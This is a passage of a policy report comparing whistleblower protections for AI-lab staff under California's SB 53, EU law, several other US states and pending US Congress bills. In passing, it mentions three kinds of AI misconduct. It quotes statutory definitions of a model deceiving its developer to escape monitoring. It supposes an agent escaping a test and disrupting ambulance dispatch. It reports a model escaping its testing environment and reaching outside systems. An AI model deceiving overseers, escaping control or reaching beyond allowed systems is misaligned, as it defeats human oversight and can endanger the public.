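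Only "covered employees" get the new protection for reporting dangers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), causing death, injury or loss of property
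- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or gets hurt
- a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The researcher whose managers deleted a worrying test result would very probably qualify, because assessing such risks was her job. It is less clear whether a network engineer would. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense addressing the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading could cover much of a lab's staff. A narrow reading could cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. The broad reading has some support in the text, since the legislature told courts to construe the act liberally. But an employee has to decide whether to speak before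 a court has ruled on which reading is right.

SB 53 does not protect contractors, though one who works full-time for a single lab for years might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Labs often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, so the law leaves out people who are likely to find problems. It also leaves out the staff of outside evaluators, including those who now work inside the labs.

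### How bad the danger has to be

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". This is nearly the federal test, but SB 53 also requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

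The threshold depends on how much harm an incident would do, and the law gives no figure for how likely the incident must be. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that a model will help someone build a weapon that kills 1,000 people. Her colleague is certain that an unsupervised agent will disable a hospital's computers and kill 40. The hospital failure has the higher expected death toll, 40 against 20, but only the weapon could be a catastrophic risk, and only if a court considers 2% "material".

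Other limits have little to do with how many people might die. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out doesn't count, however large it is, unless the model has also escaped control. Risks from lawful federal government activity don't count either, and several smaller incidents can't be added together. The billion-dollar alternative may also be of limited use, because the employee still has to show a danger to public health or safety, and a huge theft from bank accounts might not be one.

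If a test shows that a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen, an employee probably has reasonable cause to believe the model is dangerous. It is much harder to have reasonable cause to believe that the toll would exceed 50. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this uncertainty will keep employees from reporting, and notes that some states' laws protect reports of significant harm to even one person.

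### Reporting a violation instead

An employee who reports a violation of SB 53 often does not have to meet the catastrophic threshold. The law requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must summarise its assessments of those risks and the results. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

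These duties help employees because California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every employee who reports information they reasonably believe discloses a violation. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people without safety roles. The researcher with the deleted test result could compare it with her lab's published summary. If the summary was misleadingly reassuring about the tests, she could report that without estimating how many people the model might kill.

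SB 53 makes some of a lab's voluntary promises enforceable and gives employees a safe way to report that the lab has broken them. It also gives the lab a reason to make its promises vaguer.

### The channel a large developer must run

A large frontier developer must have a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Every month, it must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what the company has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. On paper, this is considerably better than the DoD Hotline, which doesn't have to reply to complainants. Because the monthly updates must reach people who reported anonymously, the process practically has to include something like a two-way mailbox.

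The developer has no duty to give the quarterly briefing to an officer or director whom the employee has accused. Read literally, though, this exception doesn't forbid a colleague to show that person the report. It also depends on the employee knowing whom to accuse. If she blames her manager for deleting the result and doesn't know that the chief executive ordered it, the chief executive will get the briefing.

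SB 53 does not define what makes an internal reporting process "reasonable". The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company might give the process to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive who could be the subject of a report. SB 53 also does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. She could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no protection under SB 53 because her concern was sincere but poorly supported.

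Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by writing to them each year. Luskin (2025) counts this among the law's strengths in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The requirement is easy to meet and could do a lot of good if the notice explains who is covered.

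### Reports to the Attorney General

A covered employee may skip the company's channel and report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. The statute doesn't define "federal authority", so it's unclear whether a member of Congress counts. The statute doesn't protect disclosures to the public, even when the danger is imminent.

The Attorney General already runs a whistleblower hotline, and covered employees may use it for reports under SB 53. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the office must refer calls to the appropriate government authority and keep both the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review. The Institute for Law & AI seems to overlook this duty when it objects that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirement, but its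 concern is fair for the period after the initial review.

SB 53 lets the Attorney General pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Before doing so, the office must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't list risks to the employee among these, but it does prohibit the Attorney General's annual report from compromising an employee's confidentiality. Members of the public can't obtain employees' reports through a records request.

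The Attorney General's power to act on a report is less clear. The office can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for it to intervene when a danger is lawful. A researcher who warns about a lawful release may therefore be protected from losing her job, but the release could still go ahead.

The annual reports begin on January 1, 2027, and will contain anonymised totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed. They should give the public its first official count of employee warnings from AI labs. A very low number would be hard to interpret, because few people may qualify and some who do may not know that they do.

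### Proof and penalties

An employee who sues under SB 53 gets the same two-step burden of proof as a federal civil servant, including the "clear and convincing" standard for the employer. If she wins, the court may award her lawyer's fees.

She can also ask a court for a temporary order before trial. To get one, she must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force while the company appeals. It may matter more to someone who has just lost her income than anything she could win years later.

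Fines will do little to deter a lab. The Institute for Law & AI puts California's penalty for whistleblower retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much every ten or eleven minutes. SB 53's larger penalties, up to $1 million, apply to breaches of its safety and transparency rules, not to retaliation. A lawsuit by the employee is the more serious threat, since the employee can claim damages and the company may have to hand over its internal messages.

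SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. This addresses part of what OpenAI's exit agreements did, but a lab could still try to stop a former employee from criticising it in a newspaper.

### How the bill narrowed

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. In the first week of September 2025, legislators narrowed this to employees with safety duties, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". By contrast, an expert group convened by the governor recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

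The people responsible for the changes have not explained them in detail. A spokesman for Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details.

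The Signals Network, which represents tech whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy both supported early drafts but were disappointed by the final text. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. She overstates the standard of proof, but she is right that few employees could confidently estimate a death toll.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the compromise. He said that protecting too many people would lead to more unfair use, and that the sponsors took seriously the labs' fears of losing trade secrets and being drawn into public disputes. The trade-secret argument is weak because the law California passed protects only disclosures to the government and within the company. Even if the law covered contractors, one who took secrets to a newspaper would have no protection. Gandhi's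 concern about unfair use is more reasonable, but employees on the safety team could misuse the protection just as easily.

The San Francisco Public Press went further and reported that SB 53 mostly protects employees only after someone has died or been hurt, but the statute lets a covered employee report a danger before anything has happened. Although most of the events the law defines as critical safety incidents involve actual harm, that definition determines which employees are covered and which incidents a company must report. Wiener told the paper that he thought the law applied both before and after harm, which is correct.

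Federal civil servants have been protected for decades when they report dangers that break no law, and the paper found similar protection in laws on aviation, cars and railways. This makes his suggestion that such protection was new less convincing.

In November 2025 Wiener said he had no plans to update SB 53. California's most prominent AI laws of 2026 dealt with other matters, such as independent audits, children's safety and employers that let software decide whom to dismiss, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

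### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires every member state to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety and financial services. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act, starting August 2, 2026. Employees sue under the national law that implements the Directive, so compensation and procedure differ between countries such as Ireland and France.

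The Directive protects nearly everyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, board members, job applicants and former workers. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of the report. Protection for relatives could matter in AI, where couples sometimes work for the same lab or for companies that do business with each other.

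The Directive covers breaches, including likely future breaches and attempts to hide them, but unlike SB 53, it has no separate category for dangers that break no rule. The AI Act makes up for much of this by imposing broad duties on developers of the most capable AI models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep adequate cybersecurity. An employee who thinks one of these models is dangerous can often describe the problem as a failure to reduce a systemic risk.

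Employers with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Employees may also go straight to a national authority, which has the same deadlines but can take six months to give feedback in justified cases. Each member state decides whether channels must accept anonymous reports, but the Directive protects an anonymous reporter whose identity later becomes known.

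The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy reflects the Directive's confidentiality rule, which is stricter than the one for American inspectors general. Only authorised staff may learn who the reporter is unless she consents. Her identity may also be disclosed in official investigations and court proceedings when the law requires it and disclosure is necessary and proportionate. She must normally be warned first and told the reasons.

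Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, an employee who goes to court must establish that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove it had properly justified grounds for its action. This initial burden is lighter than under SB 53, which also requires her to show that the report contributed to her dismissal. But the Directive doesn't require clear and convincing evidence from the employer, as SB 53 does, so a lab with a decent reason may find it easier to win in Europe.

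The Directive also protects some people who go public, under the conditions that OpenAI's appendix mentions. An employee must normally report to an authority first and give it time to act, though she doesn't have to tell her employer. She can go public without doing so if the danger is imminent or manifest, or if the authority probably wouldn't deal with the problem. A contract can't waive any of these rights, which makes an exit agreement like OpenAI's much less useful against her.

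Since November 2025, employees have also been able to report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Its online tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets staff send the reporter updates and questions. For the tool's first eight months, the Directive did not expressly cover breaches of the AI Act, so people who used it relied mainly on anonymity for protection. They now get the same protection as people who report to a national authority. But the Directive's deadlines apply to national authorities, so it is less clear how long someone must wait for the AI Office before going public.

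The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, partly covers dangers that involve no rule violation. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. It lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed the chapter that contains these points, and Meta refused to sign. The points are examples of good practice, so an employee would be unwise to rely on them in court.

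The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. Until those duties begin, people who work on these systems have fewer breaches to report. The delay matters less at the labs, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

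### New York

New York's RAISE Act regulates frontier developers much as SB 53 does, but without its employee provisions. The bill originally had whistleblower protections, but legislators removed them before it passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53 and gave the state's Department of Financial Services rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). None of the section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) mentions employees. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

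The omission does less harm than it might, because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects employees in every industry. They may tell a supervisor or a public body about anything they reasonably believe breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the law sets no minimum number of deaths. Reports are protected whether or not they fall within the employee's job duties, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The definition in Justia's *Retaliatory Action by Employers; Prohibition* (2022) also covers former employees and individual contractors.

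Section 740 has its own drawbacks. An employee who wants to go to a public body must usually first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. This requirement doesn't apply in some cases, including when the danger is imminent and serious or when the supervisor already knows and won't act. The employer can defend itself by showing that it had other grounds for the dismissal, and section 740 doesn't require clear and convincing evidence. The section also doesn't require labs to run an anonymous channel. An employee who wins can get her job back with lost pay, and punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful.

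### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois and Connecticut both passed laws in 2026 modeled on California's, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, but the laws differ in important details.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in force from January 2027, copies SB 53's definition of covered employees, its catastrophic-risk threshold and its internal reporting channel with monthly updates. It leaves out SB 53's two-step burden of proof and rules on temporary orders. It also creates no right to sue, and its penalties don't apply to retaliation.

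An Illinois employee will therefore depend on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which is broader. It protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public, including one who tells a board member. The new law amends it to also cover reports of violations of the AI act.

The Illinois act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but those reports come under section 20, not section 30. A judge would probably understand what legislators meant, but until they correct the text, a cautious employee may want to ask a lawyer how much of her report could become public.

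*Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) announced Connecticut's law in June. The relevant part of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) took effect on October 1, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to set up an anonymous channel. They must give "reasonable updates" rather than monthly ones. Connecticut's law improves on California's in one way, by expressly forbidding the company to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

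The rest of Connecticut's law is weaker. A model that escapes its developer's control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it also helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or commits a serious crime. The ban on retaliation forbids a developer only from having a rule, policy or contract providing that managers may retaliate, which no lab would put in writing. A manager who fires a covered employee for reporting a danger that breaks no law might not violate the ban, although the state's general whistleblower law separately protects people who report violations to public bodies. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it.

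| | California | European Union | New York | Illinois | Connecticut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report a danger that breaks no rule | Employees with safety duties | Nobody, except under the voluntary code | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Any employee | Employees with safety duties |
| How serious it must be | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Not applicable | "Substantial and specific" | "Substantial and specific" | As in California |
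| Channel the company must run | Anonymous, with monthly updates | Feedback within three months | None | Anonymous, with monthly updates | Anonymous, with "reasonable updates" |
| Protection for going public | No | Yes, on conditions | No | No | No |

Congress could still override some of the state laws.

### The engineer who isn't on the safety team

Suppose an engineer maintains the payment software at a large AI lab. While fixing a server, he notices that the lab is testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, on machines with an open internet connection. He thinks an agent could escape and disrupt an ambulance dispatch system. He expects this might injure ten people and cost $5 million. His manager already knows about the connection and tells him to stick to payments. The engineer reports it to the government, and the lab fires him.

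In California, SB 53's protection for reporting dangers doesn't help him, because he has no safety duties and ten injuries are far below the threshold. He would need to report a violation instead. If the lab promised in its published framework to isolate agents during tests, the open connection may breach that framework, and section 1102.5 would protect his report to the Attorney General. If the lab promised only "appropriate safeguards", his case is much weaker. His employer wrote the framework, and he may never have had a reason to read it.

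If he worked in the lab's Dublin office, his job and the number of injuries would matter much less. He would have to connect the problem to a breach of the AI Act, most plausibly of the duty to reduce systemic risks or to keep adequate cybersecurity. The lab could answer that the Act exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market, which would be a serious argument if the agents ran on an unreleased model. But the Directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a report falls within its scope, so he could be wrong about the exemption and still be protected. If the authorities then did nothing within the time limit, he could take the story to a newspaper.

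New York's law would suit him best. Section 740 doesn't require him to work in a safety role or the lab to have broken a rule, and a specific fault that could delay ambulances is very probably a substantial and specific danger. He has told his manager, who already knew and refused to act, so he could go to a public body. If he expected the agents only to steal money, his case would be harder, because theft doesn't clearly endanger anyone's health or safety, and he would have to show that he reasonably believed the lab was breaking the law.

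## The AI whistleblower bills before the US Congress

Congress has never passed a whistleblower law for AI, so the engineer's rights depend on which office he works in. Between May 2025 and June 2026, members of both parties made three proposals to protect AI employees from retaliation. In July 2026, the sponsors of one of those proposals introduced a new AI safety bill that left the protection out.

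### The gap in federal law

The federal law that protects civil servants who report a substantial and specific danger doesn't cover private-sector employees. Congress has protected them one industry at a time. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin lists protections for nuclear workers in 1978, airline staff in 2000 and Wall Street employees in 2010. These laws mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. A researcher at an AI lab may be protected if she reports that the company lied to investors, but she could have no protection under these laws if she warns that a model is dangerous and no law has been broken.

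*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from the environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

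Labs that sell to the Pentagon may be a partial exception. A separate statute protects employees of defence contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to extend that protection to retaliation ordered by a federal employee, according to the Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). A lab could still argue that the statute doesn't cover reports of a danger unrelated to its contract.

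### What each text would do

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

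Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 269-page package, which would protect whistleblowers under Section 113. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which keeps the package's safety rules for the most advanced models.

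The table's entries for the defence amendment follow Sayidali and colleagues' description of it.

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Defence-bill amendment | Great American AI Act, section 113 | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected people | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees and contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Nobody |
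| Reportable matters | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Nearly identical | Violations of federal law involving AI; possibly dangers too | Critical safety incidents, without protection from retaliation |
| Recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with power to act | Nearly identical | Same as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Commerce Department |
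| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal costs | Nearly identical | Same as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | None |
| Arbitration and NDAs | No contract can waive these rights or force arbitration first; NDAs not named | Nearly identical | Same as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No provision |

Sayidali and colleagues count the coverage of contractors as an improvement in the defence amendment, but Grassley's original bill already covers them.

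The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would protect a nurse who reports a dangerous diagnostic system as well as a researcher at OpenAI. It covers dangers to national security in addition to the usual dangers to public health and safety. But it lets employees report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than the danger itself. If a researcher discovers that a model helps with pathogens and tells her manager right away, nobody has yet failed to respond. A court would probably protect her anyway, since it would make little sense to protect her only when she repeats the warning. Congress could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

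An employee whose company punished her would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill takes its burden of proof from the law for airline staff, which uses the same two-step test as the civil service. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with her losing the job and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, an accusation she denies. If the bill covered her objections, the timing would probably get her past the first step of the test and leave OpenAI with the burden of proof.

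Grassley's bill borrows its complaint procedure from the airline law, which gives employees 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. The bill allows lawsuits up to six years after the retaliation, but only from people who complained to the department first. An employee who waited four months to complain might therefore have already lost the chance to sue.

Neither Grassley's bill nor section 113 requires a lab to run an anonymous channel or tell staff about their rights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the California and Illinois laws require both. Grassley's bill also doesn't require the agency or member of Congress who receives a report to keep the employee's name secret, and it offers no cash awards.

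Luskin would also let employees report that a company had broken its own safety and security rules. She gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024 as an example. SB 53 already does something similar for the frameworks that large developers publish. A drawback of extending this to every internal rule is that a company with strict rules would expose itself to more reports than a company with none.

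### Whether section 113 covers lawful dangers

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes section 113 as protecting reports of violations of federal AI law. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) is broader. It covers any violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI, which could include lying to investors about a model's test results. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the civil service law, one of which lets federal employees report a substantial and specific danger.

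If the cross-reference applies the civil service categories to everyone section 113 covers, an AI researcher could report a danger to public health or safety even if it broke no law. But the civil service provision protects federal employees and applicants, so a lab could argue that a private researcher can't make a disclosure under it. The researcher could reply that the cross-reference would then add almost nothing, because federal employees already have that protection.

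In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) reads section 113 as protecting only reports of violations. He concludes that it adds little because state laws already protect such reports, including in California, where most of the relevant employees live. He doesn't discuss the cross-reference, but an employee would be wise to assume he is right until a court decides otherwise. Even on his reading, section 113 would offer double back pay and a jury trial. Bullock also reported that Trahan's office had signalled it might be willing to fix the section.

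The sponsors dropped the whistleblower protection from the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists nine sections, none of them on whistleblowers. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), doesn't explain the omission. Obernolte may prefer to pursue the protection through H.R. 3460, his own version of Grassley's bill.

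The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would still give employees somewhere to report. It would require the Commerce Department to set up a confidential way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. Only officials who need the information could see the reports, though state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The department would have to review developers' reports, but it "may" review those from the public, the same discretion that inspectors general have over employees' complaints. The bill would not protect an employee whose lab found out that she had used this channel.

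Grassley's bill would best protect the engineer who reported the open internet connection, because his job title and the number of likely injuries wouldn't matter, and his manager had already refused to act. Under section 113, he would need to identify a violation of federal law or persuade a court to accept the cross-reference. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't protect him, and he would have no incident to report because no agent has escaped yet.

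### Three gaps in the proposals

Sayidali and colleagues support Grassley's bill but argue that it and the other proposals leave three gaps. Koch, a co-author, runs AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protection. Readers can check the argument against the text of the proposals.

One criticism of the bills is that they help an employee only after she has spoken up, and their text supports this. They stop a company from using a contract to take away her rights under the bills, but they don't penalise the company for asking her to sign such a contract. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 does. Congress could copy the rule, but it would also have to choose an agency to enforce it, since AI has no equivalent of the SEC.

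Unpaid outside testers have no protection either. Grassley's bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, so an academic who tests a model for free has no employer under the bill. The gap also affects consultants who work inside a lab but are paid by their own firm, because the lab could cut off their access after a report without being their employer. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a lab may fairly exclude a tester who breaks its terms of service. A narrower rule could forbid labs to exclude anyone for reporting to the government. Congress would also need a remedy other than double back pay, since an unpaid tester has no wages to recover.

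The bills also don't name equity clawbacks, in which a company cancels shares that an employee has already earned. This is the weakest of the three complaints, because Grassley's bill covers former employees and forbids a company to discriminate "in any other manner" in the terms of employment or "post-employment". A court could easily apply those words to cancelled equity or to exclusion from a tender offer. Sayidali and colleagues worry that a court might not, or might consider the value of a private company's shares too speculative. A judge could avoid the valuation problem by ordering the company to give the shares back.

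Equity would still count for less than salary. If a researcher earns $400,000 a year, spends a year out of work, and loses $2 million in vested equity, she would get $800,000 in back pay, twice her lost salary, but the bill doesn't double the equity.

Naming clawbacks in the bill would not by itself have solved Daniel Kokotajlo's problem at OpenAI. The bill forbids retaliation for reporting a danger or violation, or for helping an investigation, but OpenAI threatened the equity of people who refused to sign its exit papers, whether or not they had reported anything. Congress would have to ban the threat itself to stop that, which is another reason to copy the SEC's rule.

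### Objections to broad protection

Fears about trade secrets and unfair claims helped narrow SB 53, and they also apply to Grassley's bill. Like SB 53, the bill doesn't protect leaks to newspapers or competitors. But an employee could go to any member of Congress, and few of the 535 offices can securely store an account of how a model helps with a pathogen. A leaked report about an unpatched security flaw could also help a thief. The bill has no rules for handling such material. A designated office with secure storage would be safer, provided employees didn't have to wait for instructions from the person they were accusing before contacting it, as intelligence staff sometimes do.

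Trade-secret law also creates a problem for employees. It lets people reveal a secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't mention dangers that break no law. Because Grassley's bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, a lab could argue that an employee lost her protection by describing a secret model that was dangerous but broke no law. Congress could prevent this by extending the trade-secret exemption to reports of danger.

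The bill requires a reasonable belief, but some employees will still make claims in bad faith. Under the airline procedure, an employer can recover only up to $1,000 in legal fees for a frivolous or bad-faith complaint. Since the bill covers any business that uses AI, the Labor Department could also receive many ordinary workplace disputes, which might delay its response to serious warnings from the labs.

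### The override of state laws

The Great American AI Act would give employees the protections in section 113, but it would also bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could keep laws of general applicability and rules for models already in use. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

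General whistleblower laws, such as New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5, would survive. SB 53's employee provisions are less secure because they apply only to frontier developers.

Whether they survive would depend on what "specifically regulating" means. Bullock found no existing override that uses the phrase, and he expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which federal law barred states from doing.

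Under that approach, SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive, since a lab can stop punishing researchers without changing how it builds a model. It is less clear whether the requirement for an anonymous channel would survive. The draft's definition of "development" includes deciding, before release, whether a model is safe enough, and a lab could argue that a compulsory channel with quarterly briefings for directors regulates that decision.

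A safety researcher in California might therefore have a state right that her lab disputes and a federal right that may not cover dangers that break no law. Section 113 has no expiry date, so the federal protection would at least outlast the override. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but he thinks its broad override would make it do more harm than good.

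The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower. Trahan's office says it would bar new state obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and names SB 53 among its targets. Protection from retaliation isn't on that list, so SB 53's employee provisions would have a better chance of surviving. If the override removed SB 53's transparency rules, Californians could no longer report breaches of them, but section 1102.5 would protect reports that a lab had broken the federal rules replacing them.

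### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Grassley's bill went to a Senate committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2025) showed no further action a year later. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, written for the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill, describes both that bill and H.R. 3460 as still pending. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. The Great American AI Act was only a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act has taken over its rules for frontier developers.

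The defence-bill amendment had the best prospects because Congress passes a defence bill every year, but it was competing with many others. The Congressional Record shows senators filing more than 100 amendments on June 23 alone and still filing more in mid-July. Most such amendments never get a vote. Sayidali and colleagues still treated this one as a live proposal in late August, but its fate since then is unclear. Even if the Senate adopted it, House and Senate negotiators could have removed it from the final text.

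Democrats in both chambers announced two more AI plans in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. One would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the other deals with catastrophic risks. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

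## What is known about whether such channels are used and work

Legislators have very little data on how lab employees use existing disclosure channels as they decide whom to protect. Most research on internal reporting is based on ordinary companies, whose hotlines deal with harassment, theft and falsified accounts far more often than with warnings of disaster.

### Hotlines at ordinary companies

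In the most informative study, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), accounting professors Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million reports made through the internal systems of more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which provides hotlines to over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

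Companies whose employees used the system more had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they did have them. In an early version of the study, each standard deviation of extra use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average company and one whose hotline is busier than those of five in six others.

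Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, take a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early. Many executives would have expected it to be a bad sign. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*, the professors recall leadership teams whose stated goal was to have no reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

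That is plausible, but the study can't show that reports prevent lawsuits. The companies with busier hotlines were also typically older and more profitable. Good managers may encourage people to speak up and, separately, commit fewer violations. Researchers can adjust for company size and profits, but they have no good measure of whether managers listen. A company facing many lawsuits may also frighten its staff into silence. Every company in the data had already bought a hotline, so the study compares busy hotlines with quiet ones and provides little evidence about companies that have none.

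U4, an anti-corruption research centre, cites the study when describing how internal reporting systems benefit organisations, but a correlation doesn't show that the systems caused the benefits. NAVEX also had a commercial interest in the result, though that doesn't make the data wrong.

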